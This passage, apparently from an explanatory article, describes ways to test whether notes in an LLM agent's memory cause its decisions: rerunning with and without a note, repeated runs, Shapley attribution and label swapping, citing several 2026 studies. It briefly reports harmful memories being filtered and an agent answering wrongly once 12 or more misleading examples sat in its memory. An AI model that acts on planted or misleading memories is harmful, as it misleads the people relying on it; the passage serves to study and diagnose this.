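Logs are long, so reading the whole record before every decision takes a lot of computation. It may not help much either, since the models that Chen and colleagues tested made many mistakes even when given the full conversation. Comparing a note with the log works better as a separate step, for example before an action that would be hard to undo. A log shows only what people said or what the agent did, so if the client's assistant gave the wrong day, the note will match the log and the comparison won't catch the error.

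### Running a decision again without a note

An engineer can test whether a note caused an agent's decision by removing the note and running the agent again from the same point. If the agent books Friday with the note but asks the client without it, the note made the difference. Psychologists cannot remove a claim from a person's memory and have them decide again, so they compare groups. This gives the average effect of misinformation but does not show whether it changed a particular witness's answer.

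Several methods use similar comparisons to decide which memories an agent should use or keep. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, defines the usefulness of a memory as:

usefulness = score with that memory alone − score with no memory

This requires the right answer, which an agent at work usually does not have. The system rejected 99 per cent of harmful memories in tests, but it also had access to annotations that marked them as harmful, so the comparison may not explain the result. *ConMem* (2026) applies the idea before storing a memory. It makes up future requests, including one where changed circumstances mean the memory no longer applies, and compares the agent's replies with and without the memory.

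One rerun is not enough, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that this happens with hosted models even at temperature 0. *ReplayRCA* (2026) changes an agent's actions rather than its notes. It runs the agent five times after the changed action and five times after the original one, which serves as a placebo, then compares the results. An engineer testing a note would likewise need repeated runs with and without it.

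Testing a note's influence by removing it can also give the wrong answer if another note supports the same decision. Suppose the store contains "client prefers Friday" and "booked Friday, as client prefers". The agent books Friday in 90 per cent of runs if it has either note or both, and in 10 per cent if it has neither. Removing one note changes nothing, so neither seems to affect the decision, but removing both lowers the rate by 80 percentage points.

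The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides this effect between the notes. It adds them in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Here the first note added always raises the rate by 80 points and the second by nothing, so each note gets 40 points. With 20 notes there are more than a million combinations, so in practice an engineer has to test a sample. Shah used this approach for the steps in an agent's run. In an artificial case where a failure required two wrong steps, the method gave them almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45, as it should. Testing one step at a time overstated the total effect.

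The number of supporting notes can also matter. In an example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent answered a question correctly with up to eight misleading examples in memory but wrongly with 12 or more. If the memory held 20 such examples, removing any one of them would probably not change the answer.

Reruns also need a safe copy of the agent's surroundings, because an engineer cannot pay a real invoice ten times to test the agent. The two replay methods use simulated tools or an environment that they can restore exactly, but a real client or carrier may respond differently each time.

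Changing a note can be more informative than removing it. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a record of past actions and their scores. The model's choices changed when they swapped the scores between actions, but not when they moved each action together with its score to another place in the record. The model was therefore using the results and not just the order of the list. To allow for random variation, Xu and colleagues subtracted the disagreement between repeated runs on the same record. An engineer could test source labels in the same way, by swapping the labels on two conflicting notes without changing their text and checking whether the agent's decision follows the label.
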